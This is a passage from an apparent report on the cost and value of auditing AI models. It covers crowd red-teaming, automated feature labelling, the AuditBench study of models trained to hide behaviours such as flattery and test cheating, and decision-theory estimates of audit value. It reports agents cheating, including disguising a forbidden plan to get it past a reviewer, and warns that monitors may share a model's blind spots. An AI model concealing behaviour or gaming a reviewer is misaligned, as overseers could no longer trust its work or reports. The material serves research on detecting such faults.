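About 50 people made 80% of the attempts. Some of them reused a template, such as a request for an insulting word beginning with a given letter, and changed only the details. Most workers received a fixed payment for every five conversations, so reusing a template was a sensible way to earn money, but it added little to the search for faults.

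The crowd also missed whole types of attack. The models' training data included some computer code, but the researchers saw no attempts to make them write malicious programs. In informal tests, the researchers got a model to produce offensive text by asking it to play a malevolent character, an attack that was also absent from the crowd's data. Both gaps suggest that a crowd working from those instructions would find only a limited range of faults, however large it was. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly notes that a red team's results can depend on its members and instructions.

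Attackers and reviewers did not always agree on which attacks had succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.32 when the attacker and three reviewers rated success on a five-point scale, and 0.55 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure and excluded the attacker's. If auditors disagree about what counts as a fault, hiring more of them will produce more disputes as well as more findings.

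Agreement can be higher when people interpret a network's features. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two experienced researchers independently judged how plausible the explanations of 40 features were, and their agreement, on a similar scale, was 0.84. When they classified the relationship between what activates a feature and what it does to the model's output, they chose the same category for 70% of the features, and agreement fell to 0.58.

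High agreement does not prove the explanations right, because two people can accept the same plausible mistake. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), in which two researchers rated features together, acknowledges that they might have missed the more abstract ones. Both researchers would then have missed any fault in those features.

### The cost of working together

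The formulas above assume that every auditor examines the whole network. A thousand people auditing a large network would have to divide it up, and each part might then get only one reader. If each person found 30% of the faults in their own part, together they would find 30% of the faults that lie within a single part. Raising this to 83% would take five independent readers per part, or 5,000 people.

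Other faults span more than one auditor's portion of the network. If a fault depends on two features and the auditors divide the features at random, the same person gets both about one time in ten with ten auditors, but only about one time in 1,000 with 1,000 auditors. Dividing the network into natural modules would help, if auditors could find them. In the experiment with 12 planted faults, pictures of individual neurons inside the network were less useful than pictures of its final output. Casper and colleagues thought this was probably because the network detected triggers through patterns across several neurons.

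When several people read the same portion, many of their reports are duplicates. If a portion contained 100 faults and ten auditors each had a 30% chance of finding each one, they would file about 300 reports but find only 97 faults. Someone would have to work out which reports described the same fault, but doing so would also show how much the auditors' findings overlapped, which lets them estimate how many faults remain.

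Someone also has to investigate the false alarms. If auditors wrongly flagged 1% of a million features and each false alarm took a day to investigate, the work would take 44 person-years.

A new workforce would need training too. Suppose each newcomer trains for three months and takes up one day a week of an experienced researcher's time (both figures are invented). Training 1,000 people would then take 250 person-years of the trainees' time and 50 of their teachers', at a total cost of $75 million. By mid-2025 the field had only a couple of hundred researchers, so training everyone at once would have given each of them about five students, enough to fill their working week.

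### Raising the ceiling

Adding auditors of the same kind helps a team find more of the faults that such auditors can recognise. To find other faults, the team needs people who notice different things, or methods that reveal faults nobody could previously recognise. *Organization Matters* (2025) interviewed 15 red-teamers and found that they rarely drew on users' perspectives. For a team like that, one person who knows how customers use the product might help more than several additional security experts.

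A tool can sometimes help as much as an additional person. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* describes a British study of 28,204 women. One reader using detection software found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women, and two readers without it found 7.06. The reader with the software recalled more women for further tests. Of the 227 cancers found in total, 170 were found by both methods, and each method found some that the other missed.

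In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools for finding hidden behaviour in language models. They trained 56 models to behave in undesirable ways, such as flattering users, and not to admit it. An AI auditor then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts when the auditor could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it had a tool that generated varied texts for the model to continue. The tool helped much less with the models hardest to audit.

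A tool with a worse overall score can still find faults that other methods miss. When the auditor could also read transcripts from software that simulates long conversations, its overall success rate fell to 30.9%. But it identified models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 when it could only chat. For models with a hidden concern for animal welfare, its successes fell from 60 to 37. A team looking for both behaviours would benefit from using both methods.

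Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many prompts a better test can save. Suppose a model is equally likely to be an unsafe one that gives harmful answers to one prompt in 1,000 or a safer one that does so for one in 2,000. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, the chance that the model is the unsafe one falls only from 50% to about 43%. Lowering it to 10% would take roughly 4,400 prompts with no harmful answers. A single failed attack could lower it as much if that attack succeeded against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safer ones. An attack that worked equally well on both kinds of model would not help auditors tell them apart, no matter how many people repeated it.

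Fuller access can also raise the limit on what auditors can find. METR and its partners, for example, discovered altered transcripts only after OpenAI gave them a much larger set. But auditors have to be able to use what they receive. In AuditBench, tools that read or changed a model's internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than the best tools that worked only with the model's text. One tool, meant to make the models more honest, reduced the auditor's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%.

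## Whether machines can do the auditors' work

AuditBench used an AI model as the auditor. If such auditors are good enough, nobody needs to hire 1,000 people, because a large workforce is justified only if no cheaper method works as well.

### Why automate, and why hesitate

An AI researcher costs about $4 an hour to run, according to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), compared with $139 for a human auditor at the rate used in this report. The AI researchers in that paper repaired faults rather than looking for them, but an automated auditor does similar work, since it also reads, runs tests and writes up results. Large jobs can still be expensive. METR, for example, used $400,000 worth of computing in the Hugging Face investigation.

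Developers can also copy an AI auditor as often as they like. Sheshadri and colleagues ran theirs 16 times on each of 56 models with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 investigations. At an illustrative one working day per investigation, people would have needed about 52 person-years. They also could not have repeated the investigations so many times, because someone who has learned what is hidden in a model cannot investigate it afresh.

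An auditor built from an AI model should also improve as AI models improve. People's reading speed changes little from year to year, so a human workforce can keep up with larger networks mainly by adding people.

When Wiblin raised automation in the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah said he preferred other options, partly as a matter of taste, because he liked the idea of people understanding things for themselves. He also said that the proposals he had heard combined immature ideas from AI safety with immature ideas from circuits research, which created many points of failure. If a hypothetical automated audit depended on four methods that each worked 80% of the time and failed independently, all four would work in only 41% of audits. Olah thought he might become more enthusiastic once researchers had worked out the individual methods.

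Filan had raised a different objection in 2020. He wanted inspection tools to rest on algorithms people already trusted, which ruled out machine learning systems unless people had first made them transparent and verified them. Otherwise, a fault in the tool could hide a fault in the model. No large language model meets this condition, because nobody has fully explained one.

Meeting Filan's condition would take a great deal of human auditing, but the labour might be worthwhile if one verified tool could inspect many models. If verifying a tool took 500 person-years and the tool then inspected 50 models (both invented figures), that would be ten person-years of labour per model. But by the time people had verified the tool, it might be too weak to understand the newest models.

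### From an auditing game to machine-written labels

In 2021, Hubinger proposed automating the auditor. He adapted the auditing game to language models. An attacker might, for example, train a model on false statements about the capitals of countries. The auditor receives the altered model without its training data and describes what is wrong with the model, and a human judge scores the description. At first, software would only help a human auditor. Later, researchers would train a language model to do the whole job, using examples of altered models with correct descriptions. Once its descriptions became reasonable, researchers would train it further on human scores of them.

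Hubinger expected the first automated auditors to be much worse than people. He was also very pessimistic about detecting a deceptive model after training had produced one. He valued the project partly because researchers would learn from it how to oversee a model during training, so that deception never developed.

Two years later, researchers automated a much smaller part of the job. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older language model. For each neuron, GPT-4 read passages of text along with the neuron's activity and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activity from the explanation alone, and the explanation's score measured how closely the predictions matched the real activity.

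Just over 1,000 of the explanations, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. The vast majority scored poorly, and people wrote better ones. OpenAI thought it promising that the method would improve along with AI, and more capable models did write better explanations. But the method worked less well when the model under study was larger, so progress in AI also makes the auditing harder.

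Vague explanations also scored too highly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives the example of activity that occurs only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An explanation that covers every use of "stop" includes all the right cases, so it scores well despite including many wrong ones. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reports high error rates even for GPT-4's most confident explanations, and little or no evidence that the neurons influenced GPT-2 as the explanations implied.

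Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, described features from sparse autoencoders, which are easier to interpret than neurons. They also changed the test by asking a model to use each description to pick out the passages that activated the feature. Many of the passages shown to the model did not activate it, so vague descriptions scored lower.

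The table gives the cost for one million features. The first row comes from the earlier illustration in which two people spend half an hour on each feature. The testing costs assume 100 passages per feature.

| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| Two people describe each feature | $139 million |
| Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model, describes each feature | $200 |
| Llama tests each description on whole passages | $5,880 |
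| Llama tests each description on marked words | $6,760 |
| Llama applies OpenAI's 2023 test, one token at a time | $187,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet applies OpenAI's 2023 test, one token at a time | $2.2 million |

Producing a description costs a fiftieth of a cent, and testing it costs about 30 times as much, even with the cheaper of the two Llama tests. By these tests, the models' descriptions were about as good as a person's. Paulo and colleagues also had people rate 81 descriptions. The best test's scores had a correlation of 0.69 with those ratings, so the tests are a reasonable guide to people's judgements but can't replace them.

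At these prices, software could do the 556 person-years of reading in the earlier illustration, but not the much larger job of checking connections. Even a good description may leave out what matters to an auditor. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that made the model produce words related to reputation, although no simple description fitted the texts that activated it. An auditor who relied only on descriptions of what activates each feature would probably overlook it.

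Researchers have since made the tests harder. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two models from different developers describe features and test each other's descriptions. Some of the test passages activate a similar feature but not the one being described, so a description that fits both will fail. Using two models reduces the risk that a model approves its own mistakes, but both models may still make the same mistakes.

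### 56 models with something to hide

AuditBench comes closer to testing the whole job of auditing than feature labelling does, because a list of labelled features doesn't show whether a model is safe. Sheshadri and colleagues trained a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, inventing citations about AI safety, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The researchers made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of teaching the model to conceal it.

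To teach a behaviour, the researchers used either 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the assistant had behaved that way. Many of the resulting models readily confessed when asked, so the researchers built software to provoke confessions and had another model rewrite the answers to remove them. They trained half of the models to imitate the rewritten answers and the other half on both versions, with the confessions as examples of what to avoid.

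The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could give the model it was auditing instructions, send it messages and hold long conversations with it. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make its ten guesses, and another model judged them.

With three of the extra tools, the auditor could write the first words of the model's answer, make the model continue a text outside any conversation, or make it write the user's next message. A model that has learned to hide something in its answers may reveal it in these other situations.

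None of these tools helped when the auditor had to write every prompt. Its success rate stayed around 35%, about the same as with chat alone. The researchers then added a second model that wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. The success rate rose to 51.6% when the tool supplied first words and 53.2% when it produced user messages, not far below the 58.0% for continuing texts.

For example, when the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers had to write messages from users, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the model treated people from different companies and discovered the favouritism. The auditor succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, but rarely found the behaviour with chat alone.

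Looking inside the model sometimes helped too. With chat alone, the auditor discovered one model's bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 attempts. It succeeded in eight when a sparse autoencoder revealed active features related to AI governance and criticism of government. But with the tool for continuing texts, which uses no information about the model's internals, it succeeded in 15.

Some tools produced good evidence by themselves but did not help the auditor, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One reason was that the auditor often ignored a tool. In two-thirds of the attempts in which it could make the model continue a text, it never did. Tools could also distract the auditor. When it had summaries of simulated conversations to read, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did without them, and in half of these attempts it pursued ideas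 from the summaries, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself.

In other cases, the auditor had the right evidence but drew no conclusion from it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave only the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. These results fit well with Olah's worry about many points of failure, because the weakness was often in how the auditor used a tool rather than in the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve, and much stronger models than Haiku 4.5 are already available.

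Some types of model were also much harder to audit than others. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest type, which had learned its behaviour from documents and imitated the rewritten answers. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest type, which had learned from demonstrations and had also seen confessions as examples to avoid. On that type, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which type a model would resemble if it had become deceptive by accident.

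The scoring was generous because the auditor needed only one correct guess in ten, and a person would still have to work out which guess was correct. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the results do not measure how often the auditor would wrongly flag a sound model. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the usual caution about planted faults also applies.

AuditBench had no human auditors for comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier game in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective, but that game used a single model, so it gives little idea of how people would do on AuditBench's 56 models.

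### Ten known faults and 28 researchers

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues tested machines directly against people, but at repairing faults rather than finding them. They used agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of fault in small language models, including deception, unsupported claims and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Five agents worked on each fault at the same time. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score from several benchmark tests. It then shared the result with the others and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

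The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on benchmarks that the agents had never seen. The improvements mostly carried over to simulated conversations and larger models, but they were partial. In two comparisons involving sycophancy, the full team of agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score.

The 28 human researchers had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. They produced 30 ideas, spending up to eight hours on each, and covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, which the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake. New teams of agents that were given the human ideas as starting points did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

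Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could revise theirs after every score. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 methods, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to exaggerate how good that method is. On three of the seven faults, every human idea either scored zero or damaged the model's general abilities, but some might have worked after a second or third try.

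The agents still cost far less per idea than people do. Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost at most $960, not counting the computers that trained the models, and could test around 150 ideas in that time. One person working for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour costs $1,200 and produces one untested idea.

They could do so only because they could measure their progress. Chen and colleagues chose faults that other researchers had already studied and turned into benchmarks, so every attempt produced a score. An auditor looking for an unknown fault gets no such signal, because finding nothing could mean either that the model is sound or that the search failed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents would have nothing to work towards without a benchmark. They also expect slower progress on faults that appear only after a model has worked for days,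 since each test would take so long.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 produce training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65% in an automated audit covering the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This result is encouraging if weaker systems will one day have to correct stronger ones. But a fault outside the ten could have worsened without affecting the score.

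### The work left for people

Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes something similar for audits. Experts in a field such as medicine would ask questions about a model, receive explanations in terms they know and order corrections, without having to understand the network. Barez's proposal is a research agenda rather than a working system. AI systems can suggest questions too, but people have to decide which harms matter and how much risk to accept.

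People also have to check the machine's findings. Suppose an automated auditor examines one million items, such as features or passages of text, and flags 10,000, and a person spends 15 minutes checking each flagged item.

10,000 items × 0.25 hours = 2,500 hours

That is about 1.4 person-years, or $347,000. If one flagged item in 100 is a real fault, people spend 25 hours for each fault they confirm. If the auditor still flags 1% of the items in a model ten times larger, checking them takes 14 person-years. Automation then makes auditing much cheaper, but the human labour still grows with the size of the model unless the auditor also raises fewer false alarms.

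Checking only the flagged items would not reveal what the machine had missed. People could read a random sample of the other 990,000, but random samples are a poor way to find rare faults. If a sample of n items contains no faults, the highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is roughly:

highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ n

Reading 3,000 items would take 750 hours. Even if they were all sound, up to 0.1% of the rest could still be faulty, which is nearly 1,000 items. Planting faults, as in the auditing game, and counting how many the machine finds would usually be better, but people have to design the faults.

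Some findings remain doubtful even after a careful check. METR could not say exactly how many agents in the Hugging Face investigation had considered warning a human, and more machine labour would not have settled what counts as considering a warning. AuditBench's auditor had clear evidence that one model became increasingly enthusiastic during conversations, but interpreted this as sycophancy. A person has to decide whether such a finding is wrong or just badly worded, since the two might call for different remedies.

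Automated auditors also need auditing. Chen and colleagues had an AI monitor check all 1,601 methods that their agents produced, and it confirmed cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Other agents copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past a reviewer. None of the methods that the study reported as its best came from cheating.

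The monitor that confirmed these cases ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents. If the model did not recognise some kind of cheating as cheating, both the agents and the monitor could have overlooked it. People could check a sample of the 1,562 cases that the monitor passed. Reading 300 of them, at one hour each, would take one person about two months. If this turned up no cheating, the highest plausible rate would be 1%, or about 16 undetected cases. Chen and colleagues also warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined agent might leave less evidence for a person or a model to find.

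### When human work is worth paying for

Once a machine has examined a model, a human audit is most useful if it can find what the machine missed. If a machine had done the audit for deception in the earlier example, with an 80% detection rate, a clean result would have lowered the chance of a fault from 10% to about 2.2%.

Running a copy of the same auditor may leave the chance at 2.2%, because the copy is likely to miss the same faults. Now suppose a person who would find half of the faults the machine misses also audits the network and finds nothing.

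chance of a fault = (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

The person has halved the remaining risk. A mediocre auditor who works differently from the machine reduces that risk more than a very good one who misses the same problems the machine does.

People who read only the passages a machine has selected, or who judge a model from a machine's summary, are not independent of the machine, because they cannot notice what it left out. To provide independent evidence, they need to choose some of the raw material themselves, talk to the model without a script and form a view before they see the machine's findings. A small team could do this for a few weeks at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars, which is little compared with the cost of reading everything.

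Independent human evidence is particularly valuable when the auditor is a model closely related to the one under audit. A developer may use one of its models to inspect another that learned from similar data, and the auditor may fail to flag bad behaviour that both have learned. In METR's investigation, the model that read the transcripts had also taken part in the attack. Using another company's model as the auditor reduces this problem, but companies train their models on much of the same text.

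Human labour adds little where machines do the work about as well and people can easily check the results. Few auditors should spend time labelling a million features when a model can do it for $200, or trying prompt variations that software can generate 100 at a time.

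## When an audit is worth its cost

The worth of an audit depends on the decision its findings could change. Even a thorough audit can be a waste of money if the people who receive the report would have done the same thing without it. Decision theorists call this worth the value of information, which is how much better people expect a decision to turn out because of what they learn before making it.

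### What a clairvoyant would be worth

Ronald Howard explained how to put a price on information in a 1966 paper, reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984). The mathematical theory of communication measures information by probabilities alone. If losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally likely, news of either counts as the same amount of information. Howard thought that a theory that ignores consequences could not show how much an uncertainty matters.

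Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. The company's costs could be anything from zero to $1 million, and the lowest rival bid could be anything from zero to $2 million. Its best bid is $1.25 million. Howard then imagined a clairvoyant who could reveal either unknown number, or both, before the company chose its bid.

| What the clairvoyant reveals | Expected profit | Increase |
|---|---|---|
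| Nothing | $281,250 | |
| The company's own costs | $291,667 | $10,417 |
| The lowest rival bid | $562,500 | $281,250 |
| Both | $583,333 | $302,083 |

The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, but knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost, because the company can use it to decide whether to win the contract. Someone choosing a question for auditors should ask what the answer would allow people to do, not just how uncertain it is. Knowing both the rival bid and the cost is also worth slightly more than the sum of their separate values. The same might be true of knowing a model's hidden fault and the inputs that trigger it.

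An audit is worth no more than perfect information about the model would be. Suppose a company is about to release a model that will bring $1 billion in benefits if it is sound, but has a 1% chance of a serious fault that would make it do $10 billion more harm than good. Knowing for certain whether the model has the fault would have a 1% chance of preventing that $10 billion loss, so it would be worth $100 million. Olah's 1,000 people would cost $250 million for a year, so employing them on this model would be a mistake even if they never missed a fault.

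In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) define the value of information as the gain from changing one's choice because of it, so information that leaves the choice the same has no value. In the example, the company should release the model as long as the chance of a fault is below one in 11, or about 9%. If an audit raises the estimate from 1% to 5%, the company has learned something but should still release the model.

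An audit that could not change the decision has no value as information, however high the stakes. If a company has promised its customers a model and will release it whatever the audit finds, the findings are worth nothing to that decision, whether the possible loss is $1 million or $1 trillion. Such an audit might still train new auditors or discourage carelessness, but those benefits alone would then have to justify its cost.

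Even a worthwhile audit can turn out to be useless. In a second paper, also in Howard and Matheson, Howard calculated what the bidding company would gain from knowing its own costs in each possible case. In 19 of the 32 cases the knowledge makes no difference, and in seven it reduces the profit, for example by leading the company to bid less than it needed to. People should judge a decision to audit by what was known when it was made, not by whether the auditors found anything.

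### The net value of an audit

For a model that a company would otherwise release, the value of an audit is roughly:

net value = p·d·q·L − (1 − p)·f·q·G − C

The first term is the expected loss the audit prevents. In it, p is the chance the model has a serious fault, d is the detection rate, q is the chance the company acts on a finding, and L is the loss avoided if it does. L should allow for the cost of training a replacement. The second term is the expected loss from false alarms, where f is the chance that auditors condemn a sound model and G is the benefit lost by stopping it. C is the cost of the audit, including any delay.

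Take the same model, with L at $10 billion and G at $1 billion. Suppose that auditors detect a serious fault half the time and condemn 5% of sound models, and that the company acts on 80% of their findings.

losses prevented = 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.8 × $10 billion = $40 million

cost of false alarms = 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.8 × $1 billion = $39.6 million

This leaves $400,000, which would pay for less than two person-years. There are about ten false alarms for every real finding because sound models are so much more common than faulty ones.

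The company could reduce the expected cost of false alarms by having a second team check each alarm before acting on it. If this lowered the false-alarm rate to 0.5%, the expected cost would be only $4 million. Alternatively, the company could pause the release for two weeks instead of cancelling it. If the $1 billion of benefits would arrive evenly over a year, a pause would lose $38 million of them, and the expected cost of false alarms would fall to $1.5 million.

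The calculation changes if the company would not release the model without an audit. Suppose the chance of a fault is 10%, L is $20 billion and G is still $1 billion. Releasing the model unexamined would lose $1.1 billion on average, so the company should hold it back. Now suppose auditors detect 80% of serious faults and wrongly flag 5% of sound models, and the company releases the model only if their report is clean.

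0.9 × 0.95 × $1 billion − 0.1 × 0.2 × $20 billion = $455 million

The audit is worth $455 million before subtracting its cost. All of that value comes from being able to release the model after a clean report, so an audit can benefit a developer as well as hold it back.

### How much labour to buy

The detection rate depends on how much labour the auditors put in. In the curve from "Whether more auditors find more faults", n person-years of labour give a detection rate of D(1 − e^(−n/T)), where D is the ceiling and T is the labour it takes to get 63% of the way there. Leaving false alarms and delay aside, and writing w for the cost of a person-year, the net value is:

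p·q·D·L·(1 − e^(−n/T)) − w·n

Another person-year is worth buying as long as it prevents more expected loss than it costs. The best amount of labour, n*, is where the two are equal:

(p·q·D·L ÷ T) × e^(−n*/T) = w

n* = T × ln(p·q·D·L ÷ (w·T))

If L is below w·T ÷ (p·q·D), even the first person-year costs more than it saves, and the best amount is zero.

The table uses a 1% chance of a fault, an 80% chance that the company acts on a finding, a ceiling of 50% and $250,000 per person-year. The first three figures are invented. With T at 50 person-years, the threshold is about $3.1 billion.

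| Stakes (L) | Best labour | Cost of labour | Detection rate | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $10 billion | 58 person-years | $15 million | 34% | $13 million |
| $100 billion | 173 person-years | $43 million | 48% | $344 million |
| $1 trillion | 288 person-years | $72 million | 50% | $3.9 billion |

Past the threshold, each tenfold increase in the stakes adds 115 person-years to the best amount of labour, because the auditors have already found most of what their methods can find. At that amount, an unlimited number of further auditors would prevent only another $12.5 million of expected losses, whatever the stakes. If the stakes are $1 trillion, raising the ceiling from 50% to 80% would prevent about $2.4 billion more. Beyond a few hundred person-years, money is better spent on improving the methods.

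The case for a very large audit depends on how slow the search is. If T is 500 person-years, the threshold rises to $31 billion. With $1 trillion at stake, the best amount of labour is then about 1,730 person-years, which would occupy Olah's workforce for 21 months. If T is only two person-years, the best amount for the same stakes is 18 person-years.

A slower search does not always justify more labour, because a search that is slow enough is not worth starting. With $1 trillion at stake and the other numbers unchanged, an audit of at least 1,000 person-years makes sense only if T is between about 240 and 15,000. No value of T justifies more than about 5,900 person-years. That much labour would cost $1.5 billion, slightly more than the illustrative exhaustive audit in "How the labour grows with the size of the model".

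Employing 1,000 auditors is easier to justify if they work on many models than if they all work on one. At the best amounts of auditing in the table, they could audit 17 models a year with $10 billion at stake in each, or about six with $100 billion at stake in each.

### When waiting costs more than the auditors

If a company delays a release for an audit, its users lose the benefits of the model in the meantime. To include this loss in C, the company has to measure it in the same unit as the other costs. Raiffa and Schlaifer give the example of a clinic director deciding whether to adopt a new drug. The director can measure the result in patients cured, and the cost of further testing by its effect on the number of trial patients cured.

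Suppose the model with $100 billion at stake would bring $2 billion in benefits a year, and the company loses these benefits while it waits. The 173 person-years in the table would take 1,000 people nine weeks. The delay would cost $347 million and the labour $43 million, which together are slightly more than the $388 million of losses the audit would prevent.

The cost of delay makes a shorter audit better. Each person-year now costs $250,000 in wages and another $2 million in delay, since 1,000 people complete one person-year of work in a thousandth of a year. At that cost, the best amount is 63 person-years, which takes a little over three weeks and leaves a net value of about $145 million. With only 100 people, each person-year would delay the release ten times as long and cost over $20 million, so no audit before release would be worthwhile. In this example, the company needs at least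 260 auditors for even a brief audit to be worth its cost.

Urgency is therefore a reason to hire many auditors even when the total labour is modest. This assumes that they can divide the work cleanly, which "Whether more auditors find more faults" gives reasons to doubt. Extra people also can't shorten some delays, such as the Hugging Face investigators' wait for data from OpenAI. Auditors can avoid some delay by starting during training, or working while the company offers the model to a limited number of users.

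### Many uses or one grave decision

When a company releases a model for general use, the stakes are the total of many small losses. If a fault costs users an average of ten cents per use, the total loss reaches the $3.1 billion threshold after 31 billion uses. After 100 billion uses it reaches $10 billion, enough to justify 58 person-years of auditing. At that volume, the audit costs about a seventieth of a cent per use.

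No single user would pay for such an audit, since almost all the benefit would go to other people, so the developer, a regulator or an insurer has to buy it for everyone. The audit can serve every user only if it covers the faults that matter to each of them.

Now suppose a health ministry intends to use a model's advice to choose between two national vaccination plans. The stakes are the difference between following faulty advice and doing what officials would have done without the model, say $20 billion. Because the question is narrow, T might be only five person-years. With the other numbers as before, the best amount of labour is about 21 person-years, costing $5.2 million.

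If the ministry has to choose within a month, it needs 250 auditors. It could not recruit and train them in that time, which is a reason to keep a permanent staff that many institutions can call on, or to audit the model long before anyone needs it for such a decision.

The ministry can also check the model's advice instead of the model. If independent experts working from the same data would notice nine out of ten faulty recommendations, the loss left for the audit to prevent falls to $2 billion, and the best amount of audit labour falls to about nine person-years. Checking the advice is less useful when a model makes millions of decisions or when the experts cannot follow the reasoning behind its advice.

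### Reversible releases and audits that go out of date

If a company can withdraw a faulty model, an audit prevents only the harm that would have occurred before the withdrawal. Suppose a fault would cause $100 billion of damage spread evenly over a year, but the company would notice it and withdraw the model within a week. The loss would be $1.9 billion, which is below the $3.1 billion threshold. In that case, monitoring the model closely after release would be a better use of the money than auditing it beforehand.

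The full loss remains if the harm comes all at once or goes unnoticed for a long time. It also remains if the developer publishes the model's parameters, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep using the model. A company might therefore be right to audit a model lightly before offering it through its own website, and much more heavily before publishing the parameters.

Further training can also reduce the value of an audit. Suppose $100 billion is at stake over a year, each new version has its own 1% chance of a serious fault, and auditors have to start again each time.

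| New versions a year | Stakes per version | Best labour per version | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 billion | 173 person-years | 173 person-years |
| 4 | $25 billion | 104 person-years | 416 person-years |
| 12 | $8.3 billion | 49 person-years | 588 person-years |
| 52 | $1.9 billion | 0 | 0 |

As updates become more frequent, the total audit labour worth paying for rises at first, because each version needs its own audit. But with weekly updates, no version is in use long enough to be worth auditing, even though users face the same stakes over the year.

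Auditors could get around this by reusing their earlier explanations. If they only had to look for what had changed, T might be five person-years instead of 50, and a weekly audit of about nine person-years would be worthwhile again. But this works only if they can tell which explanations still hold after further training. A developer could also make fewer, larger updates to the models with the highest stakes.

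### What the developer loses and what everyone else loses

A developer normally pays for the audit and the delay but bears only part of the harm if the model is faulty. Suppose a fault would cost society $50 billion, of which the developer would bear 5% through lawsuits and lost customers. The best audit for society takes 139 person-years and costs $35 million. But the developer stands to lose only $2.5 billion, which is below the threshold at which an audit is worth its cost, so the developer is better off not auditing.

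The gap matters less when the stakes are far above the threshold. If society could lose $1 trillion and the developer $100 billion, the developer would want 173 person-years of auditing and society would want 288. Legally requiring this developer to do a full audit would change its plans less than requiring the first developer to do any audit.

A developer may also be less willing to act on what auditors find. With the detection and false-alarm rates used earlier, an alarm raises the chance of a fault from 1% to about 9%. If $50 billion is at stake, releasing the model would then cost society an expected $4.6 billion, against expected benefits of about $900 million, so society would be better off if the developer did not release it. But the developer's own expected loss is only $230 million, so if it would receive most of the benefits, it would do better to release the model anyway. An audit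 that only the developer sees would then be worth nothing to anyone.

Users often gain more from a model than they pay for it, so a false alarm that stops a release can hurt society more than it hurts the developer. An official who expects blame for a disaster but not for blocking a useful model might stop too many releases.

In a 1980 paper included in Howard and Matheson, Howard argued that anyone who imposes a large enough risk of death on another person without consent is guilty of assault. He proposed letting people get a court order against such a risk unless whoever imposed it could show that they had insurance to cover the damages. Experts would assess the size of the risk, and the payments would probably be much larger than a victim's lost earnings.

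Howard was not writing about AI, but insurance of this kind would give a developer a reason to pay for audits. At a 1% chance of a fault, the expected claims on $50 billion of cover are $500 million. After a clean report from the 139 person-year audit, the chance falls to 0.53% and the expected claims to $267 million. If the premium fell accordingly, the developer would save far more than the $35 million it spent on the audit. Insurance would be hard to apply to the largest risks, because insurers may be unable to cover a loss of $1 trillion and have little experience to help them estimate its probability. "How laws and standards match scrutiny to the importance of a decision" covers rules that directly require scrutiny.

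### Guessing the probability and the stakes

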